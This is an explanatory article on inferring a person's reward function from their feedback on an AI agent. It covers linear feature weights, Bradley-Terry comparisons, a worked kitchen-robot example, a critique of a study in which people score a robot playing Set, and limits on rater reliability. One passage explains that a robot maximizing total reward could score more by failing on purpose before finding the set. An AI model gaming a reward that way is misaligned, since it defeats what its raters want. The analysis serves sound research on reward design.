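# Inferring a Person's Reward Function from Their Feedback on an AI Agent

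## What it means to infer a reward function from feedback

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from an AI agent, using their reactions to its behaviour as evidence. The agent might be a robot arm, a character in a video game or a chatbot. The person giving feedback, called the rater, watches what the agent does and then scores it, praises or scolds it, corrects it, or picks the better of two attempts. Researchers use these reactions to infer a reward function, which is a rule that assigns higher numbers to behaviour the rater wants more. This is difficult because a reaction depends on more than what the rater wants, so two people's scores for the same behaviour can differ even when they want the same thing, or match when they want different things.

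At each step, the agent takes an action in some situation, and the environment responds, partly by chance, as when a wheel slips. Researchers call the way the environment responds its dynamics, the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, and a sequence of situations and actions a trajectory. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the textbook case, in which a designer writes the reward function and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. But nobody has such a function to write down for a household robot that should put things away the way its owners like. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative of learning an estimate of the reward function from human feedback and training the agent on that estimate. The methods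 mostly assume that a true reward function exists, although according to a footnote in that paper, one might not exist for matters of taste.

### Features and weights

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table. One person minds most about the mug staying upright, another about the arm staying low. Uprightness and height are features, measurable properties of behaviour. If φ(x) is the list of feature values for a behaviour x, the standard assumption is that person h's reward is a weighted sum of them:

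r_h(x) = w_h · φ(x)

Each weight in w_h is how much one unit of a feature adds to or subtracts from the person's reward. For a whole trajectory, Losey and colleagues sum each feature over the steps and apply the same weights to the totals. Work on language models uses the same form at a larger scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that φ can be the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and a response, which has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses one shared list of features and separate weights for each type of person.

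The linear form reduces the vague question of what someone wants to estimating a few numbers, and it lets researchers compare two people weight by weight. However, somebody has to choose the features beforehand. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) objects to this for robots because a person's pushes may match no feature on the list. If the coffee robot's owner dislikes its noise, and noise is not a feature, the dislike will affect the weight of whatever feature goes along with noise, such as speed.

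### From reactions to weights

Raters don't report their weights, so a researcher needs a feedback model to infer w from their feedback. A feedback model is an assumption about how a rater's reward function produces their feedback.

For scores the usual assumption is that each score equals the reward plus a baseline b and some error:

s_i = b + w · φ(x_i) + error

Least squares then means choosing the b and w that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fit ratings from 1 to 10 by squared error in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, but they use a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

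Comparisons need something else, since the rater never gives a number. The standard model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability of picking trajectory a over trajectory b depend on the gap in reward:

P(a over b) = exp(β r(a)) / [exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(a) − r(b)]))

The coefficient β represents how noisy the rater's choices are. When β is near zero, the rater is about equally likely to pick either trajectory, and when β is large, the rater almost always picks the one with the higher reward. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is linear, fitting this model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two trajectories' features. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward doesn't affect the choices, so comparisons can't reveal a baseline. Because β multiplies the weights, a steady rater with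 small weights can make exactly the same choices as an erratic rater with large ones.

Praise, corrections and words are harder to connect to a reward function because it takes trajectories as its input, and a shout of "no!", for example, is not a trajectory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) addresses this by treating every reaction as a choice. The researcher specifies which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for, then applies the Bradley–Terry idea with one exponential term per option.

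On one reading, praise stands for what the robot did and blame for what the person had expected it to do, so praise is evidence that the behaviour was at least as good as expected. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts three other readings, each from a different training method. In TAMER, the agent picks the actions for which it predicts the most praise. In Advise, praise labels an action as right. In COACH, praise marks an action as better than what the agent usually does.

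A correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given the robot, each of which bends the planned trajectory in its own way. Losey and colleagues derive a simple update from this:

new w = old w + α [Φ(corrected trajectory) − Φ(original trajectory)]

Here Φ is the feature total and α is the step size. If the push brings the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up.

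When a person gives feedback in words, a sentence stands for all the trajectories that fit it. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted it to stay still would have said that instead. Treating the sentence as a choice among those the person could have said accounts for this. Metz and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a description gives a score to a group of similar situations, and they fit this score by least squares like any other.

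### Two raters and a cup

An invented example shows how the inference works and where it goes wrong. A robot carries a full cup across a kitchen. The features are the time in seconds and the number of spills. Ana and Ben watch one trial run, then score four more on a slider from 0 to 100.

| Run | Time (s) | Spills | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 | 0 | none | none |
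| 1 | 60 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 0 | 25 |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in time, by 50 seconds. Ana's scores for them differ by 50 points and Ben's by 25, so Ana deducts one point per second and Ben deducts half a point. Run 3 had no spills and took 40 seconds, so Ana's baseline is 50 + 40 = 90 and Ben's is 75 + 20 = 95. Subtracting the time penalty and the score for run 2 from each baseline gives the penalty for a spill, which is 90 − 10 − 75 = 5 points for Ana and 95 − 5 − 75 = 15 for Ben.

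Ana's score = 90 − 1 × time − 5 × spills

Ben's score = 95 − 0.5 × time − 15 × spills

Both formulas pass the check against run 4 (90 − 80 − 10 = 0 and 95 − 40 − 30 = 25). Least squares would give the same weights with zero error. These weights imply that Ana would accept a spill if it saved more than 5 seconds, and Ben only if it saved more than 30. They also predict other feedback, such as choices between runs 2 and 3. With β at 0.1 per point, Ana should choose the fast run with the spill about 92% of the time, and Ben about half the time.

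Suppose Ana wants exactly what Ben wants (half a point per second and 15 per spill) but uses the slider differently. She rates each run relative to the previous one, giving 50 for no change, more for an improvement, and less for a decline.

Ana's score = 50 − 0.5 × (change in time) − 15 × (change in spills)

Run 1 was 20 seconds slower than the trial and had one more spill, so it gets 50 − 10 − 15 = 25. Run 2 was 50 seconds faster than run 1 with the same number of spills, so it gets 75. Run 3 was 30 seconds slower than run 2 but had one fewer spill, and these changes cancel out, so it gets 50. Run 4 was 40 seconds slower than run 3 and had two more spills, so it gets 0. These scores are exactly the ones Ana gave, so she could either care little about spills and score each run on its own, or share Ben's priorities and score each run by its improvement over the previous one. Her scores fit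 both explanations equally well.

One more run could distinguish these two readings. If the robot repeats run 4, Ana will give it 0 again if she scores on merit, or 50 if she scores progress. But a researcher has to think of the second rule to test for it, and no further run could rule out some other explanations. A rater who thinks a spill deserves a deduction of only 2 points, but deducts 3 more each time to teach the robot not to spill, would give every possible run the same score as an Ana who scores on merit.

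People score an agent's behaviour partly by comparing it with what the agent did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. All the workers got the same instructions. For two rounds the dog followed a script and behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, the mean score for the first step of that route was 9.8 among workers whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 among those whose dog had behaved passably, and −10.8 among those whose dog had behaved well. Scores also varied a lot within each group (standard deviations of 21 to 25 points), so the dog's history accounts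 for only part of the difference between workers.

### Four reasons two people's feedback can differ

They may want different things, as Ana and Ben do if both score on merit. Reward inference is meant to identify this difference, but three others can be mistaken for it.

People may have different feedback strategies, meaning rules for turning a judgement into a score, praise, blame or silence. Marking progress is one such rule. A probably more common difference is in how people use a scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given chatbot responses, and fitted each person's scores as a slope times a shared reward, plus an offset. Pulling each person's slope and offset part of the way towards the average made the error in predicting scores 8.58% lower than using one slope and offset for everybody. So people do differ in how they use the scale. The design can't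 show whether they also differ in what they want, because it assumes the same underlying reward for everyone and, so long as the slopes are positive, predicts the same ranking of responses. A person with unusual preferences would appear only as an odd slope or a bad fit.

Two raters may hold different beliefs about the agent and its world. A rater who thinks somebody bumped the robot's arm will forgive a spill that another rater punishes, even if both hate spills equally. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it was the only one the shopper noticed. If the robot's software counts the cheaper packet next to it among the shopper's options, the software will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst of the paper's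 simulations, this kind of mistake pushed the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one.

The last reason is noise. Suppose Ana scores on merit but accidentally gives run 1 a 31 instead of a 25. Least squares then estimates her weights as −0.96 per second and −5.8 per spill, close to her true weights. If she makes the same six-point error on run 2 instead, the estimated spill weight is −2.6 rather than −5, and the formula still fits all four scores perfectly.

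Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue against treating a person's strategies and beliefs as noise, as the common models roughly do. People depart from their goals in systematic ways that depend on who they are, the setting, and how long they have been doing the task. Collecting more scores reduces random error but not these systematic errors.

The four are sometimes hard to tell apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters interpret the question differently, which could count as a difference in strategy or in belief. Ghafouri and colleagues also stress that some raters answer questions on which they have no settled preference, in which case there are no weights to find.

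### Why the difference matters

A robot trained on the merit reading of Ana's scores will spill coffee on the floor to save six seconds. If Ana was scoring progress, she never wanted that, and the robot has learned her teaching habit as if it were a goal. Corrections carry the same risk. Losey and colleagues describe people who accidentally tilt the mug while pushing the arm down towards the table. Under the update rule above, the tilt changes the weights as much as an intended correction would. They address this by assuming that each push is about a single feature and updating only that one, which helps as long as people do correct one thing at a time.

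Pooling many raters doesn't solve the problem, because some of what a system learns from their data still comes from how they answer. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences between raters can bias the estimated reward, and the effect can be large. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

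In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), modelling a biased person as merely noisy harmed reward inference far more than the bias itself did. One simulated person was short-sighted and considered only the nearby reward, which the standard model misinterpreted as a lack of interest in the larger reward further off. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, carefully chosen biases can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also find conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. That is somewhat reassuring when the feedback model is nearly right, but in Ana's case it was wrong about the whole rule, and the inferred penalty for a spill was 5 seconds when it should have been 30.

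## A robot plays Set: one regression per rater

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, which Georgiou, Wang and colleagues presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, compares how people score a robot when they all have the same goal. The researchers asked 36 people to help a robot learn the card game Set by scoring its moves from 1 to 10, then fitted a separate regression to each person's scores. The regressions fit well, and the weights vary a lot from person to person. But the raters nearly always gave the one correct move full marks, so they differed mainly in how they scored the robot's mistakes.

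### Two ways to be nearly right

Cards in the game Set vary in four ways, which the study calls dimensions: the number of shapes, the kind of shape, its colour and its fill. Each dimension has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every dimension, they are all alike or all different. For example, one striped red oval, two striped green ovals and three striped purple ovals form a set, because the shape and fill are the same on every card while the number and colour are all different. If the ovals on the third card were solid, the cards would not form a set, because only two of them would share a fill.

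The robot's boards had 12 cards and exactly one set each, so of the 220 possible selections of three cards, 219 were wrong. From a pilot study and their own experience of the game, Georgiou's team expected people to judge the wrong ones by two features:

- c, the number of selected cards that belong to the board's set (0 to 3)
- f, the number of dimensions on which the selected cards satisfy the rule (0 to 4)

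A high c means the robot is close to the answer for this particular board, while a high f means it is close to obeying the rules of the game, as with the solid ovals above, where f is 3. Either can be high when the other is low. Two cards from the set plus a badly chosen third may satisfy the rule on no dimension, and three cards from outside the set may satisfy it on three. Because each board has only one set, c is 3 exactly when f is 4. The other 12 possible combinations are all failures.

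### What the raters saw

Each participant sat beside a Stretch, a small mobile robot with one arm, which the researchers had fitted with a pointer and a screen showing two eyes. After a tutorial, the participant worked through eight boards. They first had a minute to find the set on each board, and rated how hard it was. Their own screen then highlighted the set in blue. The robot then tried the same board by pointing at three cards, and a ring or a buzzer signalled whether it was right. The participant typed a score from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), the robot nodded, and it tried again until it found the set.

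The researchers told participants that their scores would help the robot learn later, but not during the session. They gave participants no advice about how to score. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone saw the same 34 selections, 26 of them failures. The boards after the first appeared in random order.

| Board | Failed selections in order, as (c, f) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), (0,0), (0,0) |
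| A | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3) |
| B | (2,0), (2,1), (2,2), (2,3) |
| C | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) |
| D | (0,3), (1,3), (2,3) |
| E | (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) |
| F | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) |
| G | (2,1), (1,2), (0,3) |

On every board, the next selection was the set, (3,4). The script covers 11 of the 12 kinds of failure and often changes the two features separately. For example, on board C the robot picks up more of the right cards without satisfying a rule, and on boards F and G one feature improves while the other gets worse.

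The robot behaved identically for everyone, so differences between raters can't come from having watched different robots, as they could for MacGlashan and colleagues' dog trainers. But c was easier to judge than f. The robot's blue cards were highlighted, so a rater only had to count them to judge c. Judging f meant checking three cards on four dimensions, and many participants found the game difficult, failing to find the set in time on 173 of 288 boards. A rater might therefore have a large weight on c because c was quicker to see, without thinking it mattered more.

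The robot also tended to improve as it went along. Among the failures in the script, attempt number correlates at 0.29 with c and 0.40 with f (the paper doesn't report these figures, but they follow from its list of selections). A rater who ignored the cards and gave a little more with each attempt would therefore get positive weights on both features.

### The regressions

For each person, Georgiou and colleagues fitted the linear formula from the previous section with two features:

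score = b + w_c × c + w_f × f + error

Model fit, or R², is the share of the variation in a person's scores that the fitted formula accounts for. It averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.98. Every person's regression was statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that scores unrelated to c and f would very rarely produce a fit this good.

The weights differed between people. For nine people only the weight on c was significant at the 5% level, for seven only the weight on f was, and for the remaining 20 both were. In interviews after the session, people's accounts of how they had scored were consistent with these groups.

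Two raters can both give partial credit, meaning they score some failures higher than others, and still score the same failure very differently. For example, one hypothetical rater gives 1 + 3c, where c is the number of right cards, and another gives 1 + 2.25f, where f is the number of rules satisfied. Both give a correct set 10. The robot's last failure on board C has two right cards and satisfies no rule, so the first rater gives it 7 and the second gives it 1. Its last failure on board A has no right cards and satisfies three rules, so they give it 1 and 7.75. All 36 participants gave partial credit in some form.

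### How much of the fit comes from the successes

An R² of 0.84 sounds like strong evidence that c and f are what people had in mind. But some of the variation is very easy to account for, since people gave successes an average of 9.87 and failures an average of 4.20. The paper doesn't separate this part of the fit from the rest, but its published averages are enough for a rough calculation. If p is the share of selections that succeeded, the difference between successes and failures accounts for this share of the variance:

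p(1 − p) × (difference in means)² / total variance

= (8/34) × (26/34) × (9.87 − 4.20)² / 3.18²

= 5.78 / 10.11 ≈ 0.57

A formula that used only whether the buzzer had sounded would account for about 57% of the variance in all 1,224 scores. The share is probably higher within one person's scores, because part of the spread among failures comes from some people scoring more harshly than others.

The regression has no separate term for success, so we can't subtract 57 from 84 and credit the remaining 27 points to c and f. But we can put a lower bound on how much of the variation among failures the formula explains. Suppose a rater has the average R² and scores that divide in the same proportions. Failures contain 43% of this rater's variance, and the formula's errors amount to 16%. Even if every error fell on a failure, the formula would explain 63% of the variation among failures. So for a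 typical rater, the two features capture a good deal of the partial credit. For the worst-fitted person, with an R² of 0.61, the same lower bound is only 9%.

A middling R² means little here, because even a rater who gives no partial credit can produce one. Suppose a rater gives every failure 1 and every success 10. Fitting the regression to those 34 scores gives an R² of 0.68, with statistically significant weights of 1.7 points per card and 1.0 per dimension. This rater responds only to the buzzer and ignores the cards, yet would be grouped with the people who seem to weigh both features, with a better fit than at least one real participant.

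This happens because c and f are correlated. The script separates them well among the 26 failures, where their correlation is only 0.09, but including the eight successes raises it to 0.57. Both features are at their maximum in every success, so a score of 10 raises both weights without showing whether the rater was rewarding c, f, or just the win.

The same problem can affect people who do give partial credit. Say a rater looks only at cards, giving failures 1, 3 or 5 for zero, one or two right cards, and gives 10 for a set. The jump from 5 to 10 is larger than the steps before it. Since the regression can only draw a plane through the scores, it attributes part of the extra to f:

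fitted score = 0.2 + 2.6c + 0.34f

The R² is 0.96 and the weight on f is significant, although this rater never considered f. With random errors of about a point in each score, the weight on f would still be significant about half the time. Some of the 20 people who apparently used both features may therefore have used only one, plus a bonus for winning. Adding a term for success to the regression would remove this bias, because the weights would then depend only on the failures.

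### A weight that isn't significant may not be zero

The 16 people with only one significant weight raise the opposite problem. Georgiou's team describe them as having valued only that feature, but the test can't show that. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true weight were zero. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a high p-value means the data would be unsurprising in that case, and that because the test assumes a zero weight from the start, it can't be evidence that the weight is zero. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding made the same mistake, treating it as showing no effect.

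With 34 scores per person, fairly large weights can go undetected. If a rater has the average R² of 0.84 and scores as spread out as the pooled ones, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is about 0.19 points for the weight on f and 0.23 for the weight on c. An estimated weight must then reach about 0.38 points per dimension for f, or 0.48 per card for c, to be statistically significant. If the estimated weight on f is 0.3, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. At the top of that range, satisfying all four rules instead of none would raise the score by nearly three points.

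These thresholds also depend on how erratic the rater is. For someone with an R² of 0.61, the weight on f has to reach about 0.59. Two people might both care mainly about cards but add half a point per dimension. If one is steady and the other erratic, the first will probably be grouped with those who valued both features and the second with those who valued only cards, even though they have the same weights and differ only in noise.

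Halsey recommends equivalence tests for showing that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit. A reasonable limit for f might be a quarter of a point per dimension, which adds up to one point over the whole range. For a rater with the average fit, the interval extends about 0.31 either side of the estimate, so even an estimated weight of zero would fail the test. Only the steadiest raters gave scores regular enough to pass. Some estimates lie far enough apart to show that people weighed the features differently, but the study can't establish that particular people ignored one of them.

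### Training networks on the fitted scores

The researchers tested whether people who give partial credit so differently teach equally well. Thirty-four scores are far too few to train a neural network that takes only the cards as input, so they used each person's fitted formula as a stand-in for that person. They shrank the board to eight cards and generated 10 million boards, each with one set and one random selection. For each rater, they scored these selections with the formula and trained a network, by minimizing the squared error, to predict the scores from the cards alone, without c or f. They then used each network to score all 56 possible selections on each of 1,000 new boards and counted how often the true set scored highest.

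By the end of training, the networks found the set on 62.9% of the boards on average. The best found it on all of them and the worst on 3.2%, where guessing would give 1.8%. With a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, fewer than half of the networks can have ended between 20% and 80%, so most either learned the game fairly well or hardly learned it. They also differed in how fast they learned. Accuracy averaged over the whole of training ranged from 1.6% to 77%, with a mean of 37.3%.

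One possible explanation is that c is harder to compute than f. The value of f depends only on the three selected cards, but c depends on which cards make up the set, so a network can't predict it without in effect solving the board first. If so, a rater who gives credit for rules breaks the problem into smaller parts for the network, while a rater who gives credit for cards makes it learn the whole problem at once. A human watching the blue highlights would have no reason to notice the difference.

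*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training language models with reward models, which are learned estimates of a reward function. The paper proves that even if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the language model can still learn extremely slowly when the answers it is likely to produce get almost equal rewards. A much less accurate reward model that separates those answers better can raise the true reward faster. The paper also proves that the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another. In both this setting and Set, a correct ranking doesn't guarantee good teaching, but the theorems don't apply directly to the Set networks, which learned to predict scores and weren't trained to maximize a reward.

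The 3.2% therefore describes a formula combined with a learning method, not how bad a particular person's teaching was, and the study tried only one method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the method can matter. In a small simulated world, an agent had to keep itself fed, and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the trained agents did. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Some reward functions that were among the best in one setup did poorly in another.

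The formula also only approximates the person's ratings. The card-counting rater above gives a set 5 points more than the best failure, but the formula fitted to that rater gives it only 2.9 points more than a failure that has two right cards and satisfies three rules. A network trained on the formula therefore gets a weaker signal about winning than the rater gave. The researchers also trained just one network for each formula, so some of the variation could come from chance in the training.

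People who knew more about machine learning, AI or Set didn't produce significantly better networks (p = 0.13, 0.25 and 0.27). Georgiou and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume that knowledgeable people will teach better. That is sensible advice, but with 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Twelve participants said they knew machine learning well or fairly well, and 24 said they didn't. If each of the 12 is paired with each of the 24, the published test statistic implies that one group had the better network in about 65% of the pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figures for AI and Set are 62% and 61%.

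### The same best answer

The raters' formulas disagree about failures and taught the networks very differently, but they almost certainly agree about which selection is best. The set is the only selection with c = 3 and the only one with f = 4. Under a linear formula, its lead over any failure is

w_c × (3 − c) + w_f × (4 − f)

The baseline b cancels out. Every failure has a c of at most 2 and an f of at most 3, so if neither weight is negative, the lead is at least w_c + w_f, which is positive as long as one of the weights is. A rater who counts only cards, one who counts only rules, and anyone in between will therefore rank the true set first on every board. The true set also ranks first when the weight on f is negative, if the weight on c is more than four times as large in absolute value, and when the weight on c is negative, if the weight on f is more than three times as large.

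This supports how Georgiou and colleagues frame their study. They contrast it with research on people who have different preferences, and say that their participants shared an end goal but differed in how they taught it. The researchers assigned that goal, so the claim that participants shared it is partly an assumption. But the scores support it, since successes averaged 9.87 with a standard deviation of only 0.58.

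Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when several reward functions fit the data equally well, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the application at hand. An agent that will act optimally only needs to learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, and they work out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve those policies. By this standard, a robot that chooses the highest-scoring selection could use any of these raters' formulas, even though the formulas disagree.

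But Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward function that is good enough in one environment may be useless in another where actions have different effects. In Set, a robot using 1 + 3c and a robot using 1 + 2.25f both pick the correct set when it is available. Suppose the arm can't reach one of the three correct cards. The robot using 1 + 3c will then pick the other two correct cards and any third card, while the robot using 1 + 2.25f will look for three cards that satisfy three rules, even if none of them belongs to the set.

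Many tasks are like this from the start. In the kitchen example of the previous section, if no run is both fastest and cleanest, the weights determine which is best. Set is unusual because one move is best on every feature. This makes it good for studying partial credit, since the goal stays fixed while the strategy varies, but poor for studying trade-offs between things people want. Even an ordinary game of Set is less tidy, because the table may hold several sets or none. The value of f would still be clear, but c would depend on which set the rater had in mind.

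### Reward function or feedback strategy?

A fitted formula such as 1 + 3c is mathematically a reward function, but it is harder to tell whether the formula describes what the rater wants or only their feedback strategy.

The case that partial credit was a feedback strategy is fairly strong. The game gives no credit for two right cards out of three, and the participants gained nothing from a near miss. The researchers had asked them to help the robot learn, so it made sense to tell it when it was getting closer. If the robot had found every set on its first attempt, all the raters would presumably have been equally satisfied, and nobody would have discovered that they gave partial credit differently.

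Wants may still play a part. A rater might prefer a robot that grasps the rules to one that picks the right cards by luck, and a weight on f would then partly express what they value. Others may have scored according to their beliefs about how the robot learns. A rater who thinks it remembers which cards were right will give credit for cards, while one who thinks it works out rules will give credit for rules. The regression would return the same weights whether a rater's scores came from their values or from these beliefs.

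A different experiment could separate them better. The robot would get one attempt at a board on which it couldn't reach the full set, and the raters would know it would never learn from their answer. They would choose between two failures, one with more right cards than the other, or say they had no preference. A card-counting rater who no longer had a preference would have been using c to teach. One who still preferred the failure with more right cards would seem to want it for its own sake, although habit could produce the same answer.

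The distinction matters in practice because agents often maximize the total of their rewards over many steps. On board B, the rater who gives 1 + 3c would give the robot's four failures 7 points each and the set 10, for a total of 38. A robot that found the set immediately would get only 10. If the robot were trying to maximize its total score, and the board ended when it found the set, it would do better to keep failing on purpose. Subtracting 10 from every score would prevent this, because each failure would then score −3 and the set 0. This changes only the baseline, so the same single selection would still score highest.

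Experts make the same mistake when they write reward functions by hand. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to write one for the simulated feeding task, and 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. They had typically used rewards to rate how good each action was relative to the others, but the algorithms add the rewards up. Participants in the Set study also rated one action at a time, as the scale from "very poor" to "excellent" encouraged them to do.

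## How repeatable people's scores are, and what a good fit can show

The formulas for the Set players' scores had an average R² of 0.84, which leaves about 16% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be random error, and some may come from features the researchers left out. To separate the two, researchers need people to score the same behaviour at least twice.

### The same hundred clips, twice

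In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to judge a robot arm trying to press a green button. The workers watched six attempts, three of them successful, split into 100 three-second clips of one movement each. Half the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The whole series then played again in the same order, without warning. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

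| What counts as agreement | Average agreement between sessions | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Exactly the same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes a worker who picks every option equally often. Someone who gives mostly high scores would agree by chance more often. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as labels if small mismatches are ignored, but ignoring mismatches of up to two points either way allows a wide margin on an 11-point scale.

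Part of the inconsistency was drift. Between the sessions, the average score moved by more than half a point for 41 of the 45 workers who gave scores, and the share of good labels moved by more than five percentage points for 33 of the 45 who gave labels. Of these 74 workers, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. Drift can make a person look more erratic than they are. A worker who adds a point to everything in the second session gives every clip a different score than before but still ranks the clips in the same order.

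Yu and colleagues also found that workers' overall distributions of feedback differed significantly in 84% of pairs among those who gave scores and 58% among those who gave labels. But this test doesn't account for which clip got which score, so two workers who rank the clips identically will differ if one gives higher scores overall, and two who rank them in opposite orders can have the same distribution.

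The researchers built a filter called STEADY to correct for each person's use of the scale. It splits a worker's first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group. Each later score joins whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. If a score could plausibly belong to either, the filter swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one. The filter then replaces the score with a plus or minus sign and a weight, which is larger for scores further from the opposite group.

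The researchers trained a separate robot controller on each worker's feedback, using the TAMER method, and ran each controller ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. The average return of controllers trained on filtered scores was 4.22 higher than that of controllers trained on good and bad labels, and 5.12 higher than that of controllers trained on raw scores minus 5.

So a 6 can be praise from one worker and criticism from another, and it helps to interpret the score according to who gave it. STEADY can't correct an individual mistaken score, because it uses only the scores and no information about the clips. The comparison also assumes that the workers wanted what the researchers' return measured, which is reasonable when the task is pressing a button.

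In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let eight participants choose their own rating scales, which had from 4 to 12 levels. The participants rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. The researchers' method, R4, uses only the order of the levels. It repeatedly takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalizes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its level.

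The researchers trained five reward models per participant on 100 ratings, then trained an agent with each model. The hopping agents had an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for an older method that needs fixed boundaries between levels. The reaching agents also did better than the older method (−27.7 compared with −44.6).

Participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same return in the simulator. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the simulator's reward misses. The differences could equally be noise, and the study has only one rating per clip, which isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

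### The highest fit any model can reach

An appendix to the R4 paper splits the expected squared error for a clip into the squared gap between the prediction and the person's average rating for that clip, plus the variance of their ratings around that average. A better model can shrink only the gap, so the variance limits how well any model can fit.

Repeated scores reveal the limit. Suppose a person's score is some function f of the behaviour, however complicated, plus an independent error:

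s₁ = f(x) + e₁ and s₂ = f(x) + e₂

Let V_f be the variance of f across the behaviours and V_e the variance of the error. The errors have nothing to do with each other or with f, so the two scorings share only V_f. Their correlation is therefore

ρ = V_f / (V_f + V_e)

The best possible model predicts f(x) exactly and misses only the error. Its R² is

1 − V_e / (V_f + V_e) = V_f / (V_f + V_e) = ρ

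So the highest R² any model can reach is ρ, the correlation between two scorings of the same behaviour. Predicting the second scoring from the first would give an R² of only ρ², because the first contains errors of its own.

For example, suppose f has a standard deviation of 12 points across the runs and the error has a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 144 and 36, so the ceiling on R² is 144/180 = 0.8. If a formula based on time and spills reaches an R² of 0.6, it explains three quarters of the repeatable variance in the person's scores. Of the total variance, 20% is noise and another 20% is repeatable variance that the formula misses but better features could explain.

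The button study doesn't report these correlations, but its agreement rates allow rough estimates. For a worker who calls half the clips good in each session, 76.3% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. For the scores, 33.0% of pairs differed by one point, 19.5% by two and 22.3% by at least three, so the average squared difference was at least 3.1. If a worker's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the same average in both sessions, the correlation is at most 1 − 3.1/(2 × 2.5²) ≈ 0.75. Even a perfect model of such a worker would leave at least about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

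An R² can still exceed the ceiling if researchers calculate it on the same scores they used for fitting, because the formula then fits some of the noise. With 34 scores, two irrelevant features account for about 6% of the variance by chance, and 15 account for about 45%.

The derivation also requires independent errors. A rater who remembers the first score and repeats it will seem more reliable than they are, and one who learns or tires between sessions will seem less reliable than they are. The same person's ceiling also depends on the behaviours being scored. It is higher for a mixture of disasters and successes than for runs that are all mediocre, because V_f is larger for the mixture.

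Repeatable doesn't mean wanted, either, because a consistent teaching habit is part of f too.

### A formula can fit without describing how a person judges

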